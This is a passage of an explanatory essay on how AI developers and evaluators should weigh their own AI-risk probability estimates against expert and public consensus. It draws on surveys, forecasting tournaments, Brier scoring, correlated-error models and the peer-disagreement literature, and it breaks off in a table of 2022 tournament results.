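# When AI developers and evaluators should diverge from expert or public consensus on risk

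## What people believe about AI risk, and what counts as diverging

Estimates of AI risk are the probabilities people assign to serious harm from artificial intelligence, from a single very expensive accident to human extinction. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rely on these estimates when they decide whether to train or release a model. Evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or review developers' claims about the dangers, rely on them too. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probabilities, and careful people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred. A developer or an evaluator can easily reach an estimate that most experts, or most of the public, would reject. It then has to decide whether to keep the estimate, whether to publish it and how to act on it.

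In September 2022, for example, Samotsvety (2022), a team of forecasters with strong records on public prediction sites, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) by 2100 at 25%. Forecasts at the time on Metaculus, a prediction site open to anyone, implied roughly 2 to 2.5%.

Part of that tenfold gap comes from differences in the questions. Samotsvety estimated the chance of any takeover, including one that leaves most people alive, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The Metaculus figure came from a series of questions about catastrophes that kill a large part of the world's population. But forecasters also disagreed when they answered the same question. The eleven Samotsvety forecasters' answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group got 25% by dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the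 rest. The aggregate was 14% among the five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk very seriously, before they joined. The member who wrote up the results gave Metaculus little weight, guessing that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on the subject.

### Several groups, several consensuses

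A consensus is a named group's central estimate on a stated question, together with how closely the group's members agree. At least five groups' views matter on AI risk, and they differ.

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median (the middle answer) of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 responses. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for that survey, from 1,489 responses. The median doubled,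 but only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the newer answers were 21 months old when they were published in September 2026.

People who work on AI risk full time give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People tend to enter this field because they are already worried, so the 25% partly reflects who chooses to work in it. The same selection effect is visible in the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, whose mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began.

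Superforecasters, generalists who earned the name through accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, have usually given lower probabilities to the worst outcomes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament for superforecasters and specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

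The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, with superforecasters and members of the public answering alongside. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's most recent risk figures, from May and June 2026. Despite their reputation for calm, superforecasters gave the highest median estimate, 70%, for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

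There is no representative survey of AI company staff, only individual statements. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

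Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff, but it found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold such views, but they don't reliably indicate how many do.

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI risk, mostly about how worried they are. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The alarmed share of the public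 in September 2026 was therefore 17%, 37%, 63% or 73%, depending on the poll and on which answers count as alarmed.

### What a single number hides

A median can hide the fact that a group has no common view. Suppose ten experts all answer 5%. In a second panel of ten, four answer 0.1%, two answer 5% and four answer 40%. Both medians are 5%, but the second panel's mean is about 17%, and only two of its members gave the median answer. The 2023 researcher survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, resembles the second panel more than the first, although a long tail of high answers could produce the same median and mean as a real split. Only the full distribution would show which it is. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts within the institute's expert panel to disagreement between people.

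Public opinion is also split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, in 2023 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome, and later 61% and 44% were. An overall percentage would show a modest rise in concern, but not that the rise came from liberals.

Differing definitions cause more confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity can recover, and "existential" for harm that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Others use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them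 after reading one another's reasons. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks on its list. Over almost the same period, to 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, even assuming rapid progress.

These two panels may not disagree much. "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people. The 21.5% is also a mean, while the 1% is a median. The published range of 16.9% to 26.4% is a confidence interval for the panel's average, so it doesn't measure how much individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated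 frequencies.

Reports can also change a forecast's time horizon. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "this decade", which shortens ten years to about four. Groups that seem far apart can give much closer estimates when the question covers a longer period and a broader range of harms. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of sceptics gave 0.12%. For a broader class of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

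Conditions are easier to miss because people often drop them when they repeat a number. The panel's estimates were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who accepted both estimates and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. One who accepted the same estimates but gave rapid progress an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. These forecasters agree on how dangerous AI would be in each case and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is.

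The share of people who call an outcome likely is also different from the probability they give it. When 27% of voters call extinction likely, that doesn't mean the public puts the chance at 27%. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in its post *Introducing LEAP*, which presented answers to a question about the share of panelists as probabilities and later had to be revised.

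Clearer definitions would not produce agreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain some of the dispute over AI timelines and risk, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

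### Minority judgements, and belief, report and action

A minority judgement is an estimate of a risk that few members of the relevant group share, whether it is higher or lower than theirs. An estimate can be far from the median without being a minority judgement. In the second invented panel above, four in ten members hold an estimate of 40%, which is eight times the median. Whether an estimate is a minority judgement also depends on the group. An estimate of 25% for AI takeover by 2100 would have looked extreme to most superforecasters in 2022 but unremarkable at the February 2026 summit.

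People can diverge in what they believe, report or do, and one kind of divergence doesn't imply the others. Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes that the next model has a 15% chance of causing grave harm, while most colleagues would say 2%. The researcher tells a journalist that the risk is "low but real", which any of the colleagues might have said, and then votes to delay the release. The researcher holds a minority belief, but it doesn't show in the statement to the journalist. The vote may not be unusual either, since someone who puts the risk at 2% can also want a delay.

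In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon alleges that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and outsiders have no good way to check it. A report can also mislead even when nobody softens their views. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than experts or the public did, and the institute's blog post called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them thought the milestone would mean little, because the benchmark's design favours machines.

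The link between belief and action is even looser. According to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Nanda stays at the company because he believes the work there reduces the risk, while Coxon, who had similar fears, left. The gap is wider among voters. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

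*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone can hold that view without thinking disaster is probable, because a 10% chance is reason enough if they think the stakes are sufficiently high.

### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 25% is neither right nor wrong, whatever happens, but we can check many forecasts together for calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, events they consider 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and so on.

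The Brier score measures accuracy more directly. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same twenty questions. One says 25% every time, the other says 2%, and five of the events happen.

| Forecast | Score for each event that happens | Score for each that doesn't | Average over the twenty |
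| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 2% | 0.98² = 0.9604 | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.2404 |

The forecaster who gives lower probabilities scores better on fifteen of the twenty questions but has the worse total score. The forecaster who is closer to the truth will therefore often look worse on any single question.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Scoring rules like this, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, are called proper. For small probabilities, however, the penalty for misreporting is tiny. Someone who believes 5% and reports 1% adds 0.0016 to their expected score, which even a mild worry about looking foolish could outweigh.

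The scoring rule fails for extinction because nobody would be left to score the forecast if the event happened. The only score anyone can receive is *p*², so forecasters do best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a broader objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and that predictions of AI doom aren't detailed enough for that. Forecasters can partly answer this by committing to forecasts on nearer-term questions that will resolve, such as whether an AI-driven event causes $100 billion of damage. Success on those questions is evidence of skill, but there is little evidence that the skill carries over to a question about 2100.

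## How much weight a consensus deserves

Suppose an evaluator studies the evidence on an AI risk and estimates its probability at 25%, while the estimates of a hundred experts centre on 2%. The 25% is the evaluator's own-evidence estimate, the probability they reach before allowing for what others think. Their all-things-considered estimate is the probability they hold after giving other people's opinions due weight. How far the second should move from the first depends on how accurate the evaluator and the experts are, and on how much their mistakes have in common. People tend to overlook these shared mistakes, which can matter more than the number of experts.

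### Counting experts who share their errors

We can model each expert's estimate as the truth plus an error. For simplicity, we assume that the estimates are in log odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)), that errors average out to zero over many questions, and that all the experts are equally good, so every error has the same variance *s*². The correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

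The error of the average of *n* estimates is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. The variance of that sum contains *n* terms of *s*², one per expert, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of experts. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A group of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

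*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, ten experts count as about 2.7 independent ones, a hundred as about 3.3 (100/30.7), and a thousand still as about 3.3, because no group can count as more than 1/*r* independent experts.

Philosophers have argued about the same point. Worsnip's overview of the literature, *Deference to Experts*, describes Alvin Goldman's observation that a source which merely echoes another adds nothing to it, and Jennifer Lackey's reply that real experts do at least some checking before they repeat a view. Both are right. In the formula, an echo has *r* = 1 and leaves *m* at 1, while any checking brings *r* below 1 and *m* above 1, though a little checking adds only a little weight.

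*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors as typical of human crowds. At 0.1, a hundred experts carry about as much weight as nine independent ones. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because that would take a long record of such forecasts with known outcomes. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and argue with the same people, so 0.3 is probably not too high.

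Correlation between panel members' errors only shows up over many questions. On any single question, a shared error shifts everyone's answer in the same direction and doesn't affect the spread, so close agreement can come from good evidence or from a common mistake. The confidence interval around a panel's mean, such as the one the Delphi study published, has the same limitation because it reflects only the part of the error that differs between members.

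### How much of one's own estimate to keep

Now bring back the evaluator, and suppose that their error has the same variance as an expert's but no correlation with the experts' errors. Put weight *w* on the evaluator's estimate and 1 − *w* on the experts' average, which has variance *V* = *s*²/*m*. The combined estimate has variance

*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*V*

which is smallest when *w* = *V*/(*s*² + *V*) = 1/(*m* + 1). If the hundred experts are independent of each other, the evaluator should give their own estimate a weight of 1/101, or about 1%. If *r* = 0.3, the weight rises to about 23%.

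That looks like a licence to dissent, but it depends on the evaluator's error being independent of the experts'. An evaluator who has read the same papers will share some of the same mistakes. If the evaluator's error has correlation *c* with each expert's, the best weight becomes (*V* − *cs*²)/(*s*² + *V* − 2*cs*²). For a hundred experts with *r* = 0.3:

| Correlation *c* with each expert | Best weight on own estimate | Error variance (experts alone: 0.307*s*²) |
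| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23% | 0.235*s*² |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.268*s*² |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.294*s*² |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.307*s*² |

In the last row, the evaluator is equivalent to a 101st expert. The best weight is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever the value of *r*, and adding one more estimate brings almost no gain.

Even the generous weight of 23% moves the estimate only slightly from the experts' 2% toward the evaluator's 25%. Averaging in log odds gives 3.8%, compared with 2.1% if the evaluator's weight is 1%. The choice of scale matters too, since averaging the probabilities themselves with the 23% weight gives 7.4%. Greater skill raises the estimate further. If the evaluator's typical error is half the size of an expert's, and still independent, the best weight is 55% and the estimate is 8.7%. If the error is twice the size, the best weight drops to 7%. On this model, an evaluator who still holds something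 near 25% after hearing the experts is claiming either to be far more accurate than the experts or to know something that the averaging leaves out.

### Correlated errors among AI forecasters

Anyone who asks several language models for a risk estimate and treats them as a panel faces the same problem. Researchers can measure the shared error in models, though, by testing them on hundreds of questions with known answers.

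In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of one small open model bet against each other on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy, and accuracy stayed flat from five copies to forty. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, so ten models from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

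Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that graders like. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, which made the model less useful as a member of a crowd. Questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the effect, since models learn those misconceptions from the same text.

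In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen open models to questions requiring rough estimates of quantities. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied from answer to answer. Averaging removes only the varying part. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to 1.65. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question.

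Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. An observer who saw only the final answers would have seen near-unanimity, even though the panel was about as wrong as before. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), three different frontier models reduced their forecasting error by about 4% after reading one another's forecasts, when all three had the same background information. Three copies of the same model did not improve.

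Spiro compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions about real events and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. That would make the three models together about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an event happens that all the forecasters thought unlikely, all their errors are close to −1, however independently they reasoned. For the same reason, comparing the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 cited for humans is risky.

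*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what a diverse member adds to a crowd. It starts from the identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters say 20% and 60% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36, which is lower by 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts.

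Aitchison and colleagues took five models and 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, and tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used four of the five models. Dropping Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could replace it. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used for scoring and reported no confidence intervals, so the ranking of these effects is more trustworthy than their sizes. They also measured how much the models' predictions differed, not how much their errors did.

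*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result, that choosing the most accurate models is the best policy if their errors are independent but can fail if they aren't. A track record makes it possible to learn better weights. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for fifteen models on 160 past questions and tested them on 94 later ones, where the weighted crowd beat every single model and every simple average. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so weights can't be fitted this way. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, whose errors may be more or less correlated.

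### Why some pooled forecasts go beyond the average

Averaging experts' forecasts can also give an estimate that isn't extreme enough. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts saw the same flip, the pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips that both landed heads, it should be 3/4, which is higher than either expert's estimate. Averaging therefore works when experts share the same evidence, but when each has separate evidence, the pooled forecast has to reflect all of it. Pushing a pooled forecast beyond the average for this reason is called extremising.

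How far to extremise an average forecast, or push it towards an extreme, depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In an example from *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the best pooled forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the forecasters' information goes from mostly shared to mostly separate. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremising, while an average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

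The usual methods of combining forecasts push the result away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for small risks. Suppose two experts both say 5%. If each started from 1% and separate evidence brought them up to 5%, combining the evidence gives about 22%. If each started from 10% and separate evidence brought them down, it gives about 2.4%. These estimates differ by a factor of about nine, and readers can't tell which case applies from a survey that records only the experts' answers.

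### Peer disagreement

The formulas are based on the assumption that people should move their estimates towards each other. The best-known argument for this is a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update by Bayes' rule. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

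The theorem doesn't tell them to average their estimates, as an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney shows. Someone flips two coins and shows one to each of two people, who estimate the chance that both coins are heads. Each sees heads and says 50%. Each can then infer that the other also saw heads, since anyone who saw tails would have said 0%. Both therefore move to 100%, whereas averaging their estimates would have left them at 50%.

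Disputes about AI risk don't meet Aumann's conditions. People start from different priors about how often new technologies turn out disastrous, they update imperfectly, and an anonymous figure in a survey is far from common knowledge. A lasting disagreement shows that at least one condition has failed, but not who is mistaken.

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between two "epistemic peers" who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, and most people agree. This is called the conciliatory view. In Adam Elga's version, the equal weight view, people should judge how likely each side is to be right using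 what they thought of each other before the dispute.

Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast position. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other slipped, their evidence (the bill itself) supports only one of the answers, and a rule that tells both to split the difference ignores that evidence. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion counts as some evidence alongside the rest. He and Christensen disagree about whether people may use the disputed reasoning to decide who made the mistake. Christensen thinks they may not, because each friend would then conclude that the other was wrong. Kelly replies that the friend who reasoned well is better placed to judge, even if the other feels just as sure.

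Elga also noticed that messy disputes rarely involve peers in this sense. Two people who disagree about extinction from AI usually already disagree about how fast AI will advance, whether training gives systems goals of their own and how well governments cope. Each thinks the other is wrong on those related questions, so neither had previously judged the other equally reliable. That weakens the case for moving towards each other's view. It also lets each side dismiss the other without testing whose judgement is better.

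Worsnip points out a dilemma in deferring to experts, even though they are supposed to be better judges than peers. If experts are the people with official standing, they are easy to find but may be unreliable. If they are the people with a reliable record, they deserve deference, but an outsider can't check the record without already knowing the subject. The problem is worse for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, because nobody has a record on it. Worsnip also reports Michael Huemer's advice that lay people should suspend judgement when genuine experts are split, because an amateur is unlikely to settle a question that specialists couldn't. A company deciding whether to release a model can't follow this advice, because releasing it and holding it back are both decisions.

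### The case for modesty and the case against

Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, argued in 2017 that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of anyone equally competent. Lewis concluded that in nearly all cases, a person's all-things-considered estimate should therefore be whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply.

Lewis's main argument is from symmetry. Adam thinks a tree is an oak with probability 0.8, and Beatrice, an equally good judge with the same evidence, says 0.4. An outsider who knows only this would say 0.6, and over thousands of such trees, 0.6 would be more accurate than either judge's estimate. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so they should say 0.6 too. Even if Adam's reasons are good, they already went into his 0.8, and using them again would count them twice.

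Lewis also argues that people who think the experts are biased or missing something have to show that they would do better, not just that the experts are flawed. Most explanations of expert failure (ideology, career pressure, fashion) apply to dissenters too. Lewis judges that even admired contrarians are right less than half the time, though more often than chance would predict, so their views are worth investigating rather than adopting.

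Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took the other side in the same year. On Yudkowsky's account, modesty means describing oneself only in general terms, as someone who believes their own reasoning is good, and then assuming the average reliability of everyone who fits that description. But people know more about themselves than that, and probability theory requires them to use everything they know. Dreamers often believe they are awake, but that doesn't mean someone who is awake should put the chance of being asleep at a third. Yudkowsky instead recommends spending most of one's effort on the subject itself and some on working out where institutions are likely to fail, then checking the results against events.

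Lewis never claimed that everyone is equally reliable, so the example of the dreamer counts against a cruder position than Lewis's. Readers at the time challenged Yudkowsky's programme by arguing that if some people can tell when to overrule the experts, forecasting tournaments are a good place to prove it. Tournament results partly support both sides. Some forecasters do beat the average year after year, so people aren't all peers, and some can know that they are better than average. But a careful aggregate of good forecasters beats nearly all of them individually.

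Lewis's view is weakest where it depends on finding the right experts. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person has to think about physics, which is the kind of reasoning that deference was supposed to replace. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, in which a doctoral student tries to apply modesty to this subject, has the same problem. Safety researchers chose the field because they were worried, and many of their critics clearly haven't considered the arguments they reject. The student's estimate of the chance of permanent catastrophe if AI reaches human level ranged from 0.1% to 95%.

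### Double counting, and why to state both estimates

Deference causes trouble when people pool opinions that others have already pooled. Suppose three evaluators have own-evidence estimates of 30%, 5% and 5%, which average 13.3%. The first announces 30%. The second averages that with 5% and announces 17.5%. The third takes the average of both announcements and their own 5%, and announces 17.5% as well. A reader who averages the three announcements gets 21.7%. The first evaluator's opinion now carries two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third, only because that evaluator spoke first. (In an information cascade, where people stop using their own evidence altogether, the distortion is worse.)

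Everyone in this story acted reasonably, but they published the wrong number for the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to combine opinions needs own-evidence estimates, while one who wants to act on a single person's advice needs that person's all-things-considered estimate, which is their best guess at the truth. Lewis recommends publishing the own-evidence figure and keeping the other mostly for private use, but a reader who sees only "25%" may take it for advice. Stating both avoids the problem: "Based on the evidence I have seen, I estimate 25%. Because most experts disagree, I lower that to 6%."

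The distinction also answers a common complaint about modesty, that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. People can develop and defend a minority view as far as the evidence allows while admitting that it is probably wrong. The economist Scott Sumner, for example, argues for unorthodox monetary policies but says that anyone given the power to set policy should follow the consensus.

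Survey results often mix the two kinds. The Delphi panel's final ratings, which the experts gave after reading one another's reasons, are closer to all-things-considered estimates. Pooling them with an independent survey would count some opinions more than once.

### When divergence is warranted

Five conditions favour keeping an estimate far from the consensus. The group may be answering a different question, its view may be out of date, it may lack some evidence, its members may have been selected in a way that favours their opinion, or they may share an error. One objection is that dissenters always believe at least one of these conditions holds. Yudkowsky encourages people to look for such failures, but he concedes in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will find experts inadequate every time they look, whether or not it is true.

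An objection to a consensus is weak evidence if the dissenter also objects to most sound ones. Suppose one consensus in ten is badly wrong. If a dissenter finds fault with 90% of the wrong ones and 80% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance that the consensus is wrong only from 10% to 11%. If the dissenter finds fault with 60% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the sound ones, an objection raises it to 57%. It is therefore fair to ask dissenters which consensuses they have examined and accepted.

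*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) provides some evidence on when disagreeing with a consensus is justified. Ten language models forecast 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life, without seeing the price. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from a market by more than 20 percentage points, it won 80.9% of the time if the price was between 40% and 60%, and 19.8% of the time if the price was below 10% or above 90%. If winning means coming closer to the outcome, those near-certain markets were wrong about one time in five, at least twice as often as their prices implied. Claude's disagreement was therefore informative, but its forecasts moved too far from the market price, and their Brier score was 72% worse than the market's. The right response would have been to adjust the price part of the way toward Claude's forecast. The samples are small, include several forecasts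 from the same markets, and have no confidence intervals.

A difference in the question is the easiest condition to check, because the wording is usually public. It can also matter a great deal. The worried and sceptical groups' estimates came close together once the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. Because a dissenter can nearly always find some difference in wording, the test is to ask the same group the dissenter's exact question. If the answers hardly change, the wording doesn't explain the disagreement. Experts can also answer a question outside their field. A specialist may know how likely an accident is without having special authority on how much risk is acceptable, a distinction Worsnip stresses.

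Checking whether a consensus is out of date is nearly as easy, since survey dates are usually public. In TimeSeek, Claude beat the markets just after they opened, when few people had traded, but did much worse than the markets just before they closed. An old consensus isn't necessarily too low or too high, so the dissenter should be able to name what has happened since and say how far it would move the group. Someone can then ask a few members again. If they know what has happened and still give the old answer, the consensus is current.

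The best reason to diverge from a consensus is evidence the group lacks, and averaging works worst in that case. Suppose the experts say 2% and a developer has unpublished test results that are five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The developer should multiply the odds by five, which gives 9.3%, and has no reason to average that back towards 2%. But most people who think they have such evidence are wrong, as Lewis points out, because the experts already know about it or have good reasons to think it weak. A dissenter should therefore write down how far they expect the experts to change their estimates, then show the evidence to some of them, in confidence if necessary. If the experts' estimates don't change, the dissenter should give the evidence less weight. A dissenter who can't show it to anyone should at least discount it, because such evidence usually turns out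 to be already known or weak.

A group selected for its opinion, such as the attendees of the February 2026 summit, is harder to weigh. Some people join a field because they found the evidence convincing, so selection alone doesn't show that the group is wrong. One check is to compare members who arrived by different routes. Samotsvety's aggregate was lower by a little under half among the five members without deep earlier ties to effective altruism. This suggests that selection accounts for some of the worry but not most of it, though five people is a small sample. Dissenters should apply the same discount to groups that agree with them, including AI company staff whose careers and shares depend on the technology going well.

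Shared error is easier to claim than the other conditions, but harder to prove. In the earlier formulas, high correlations reduce the weight of a consensus but don't show whether its estimate is too high or too low. To show that, a dissenter has to name the dataset, method or assumption the experts share, explain which way it pushes their answers, and show that the dissenting estimate doesn't rest on it too. There are methods for finding the exact point where two people begin to disagree. The dissenter's allies need the same scrutiny. If the errors of the 59 people at the February 2026 summit had a correlation of 0.5, their agreement would carry about as much weight as that of two independent people.

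## How majority and minority forecasts about AI have fared

Checking how a group's earlier forecasts turned out can reveal whether its members share an error. Nobody can do that yet for AI catastrophe, but since 2022 experts, superforecasters and members of the public have answered many narrower questions about AI, and some have resolved. These cover test scores, company revenue, mathematical results and how much AI helps people with their work. Most groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Their record on real-world effects is much more mixed, and in two randomised trials they expected AI to help people far more than it did.

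### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament that produced the estimates of catastrophe by 2100 also included short-range questions. Of the 172 questions put to its 169 participants, 38 have resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores and, for four measures of AI progress, reports how much probability each group had put on the actual result.

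| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

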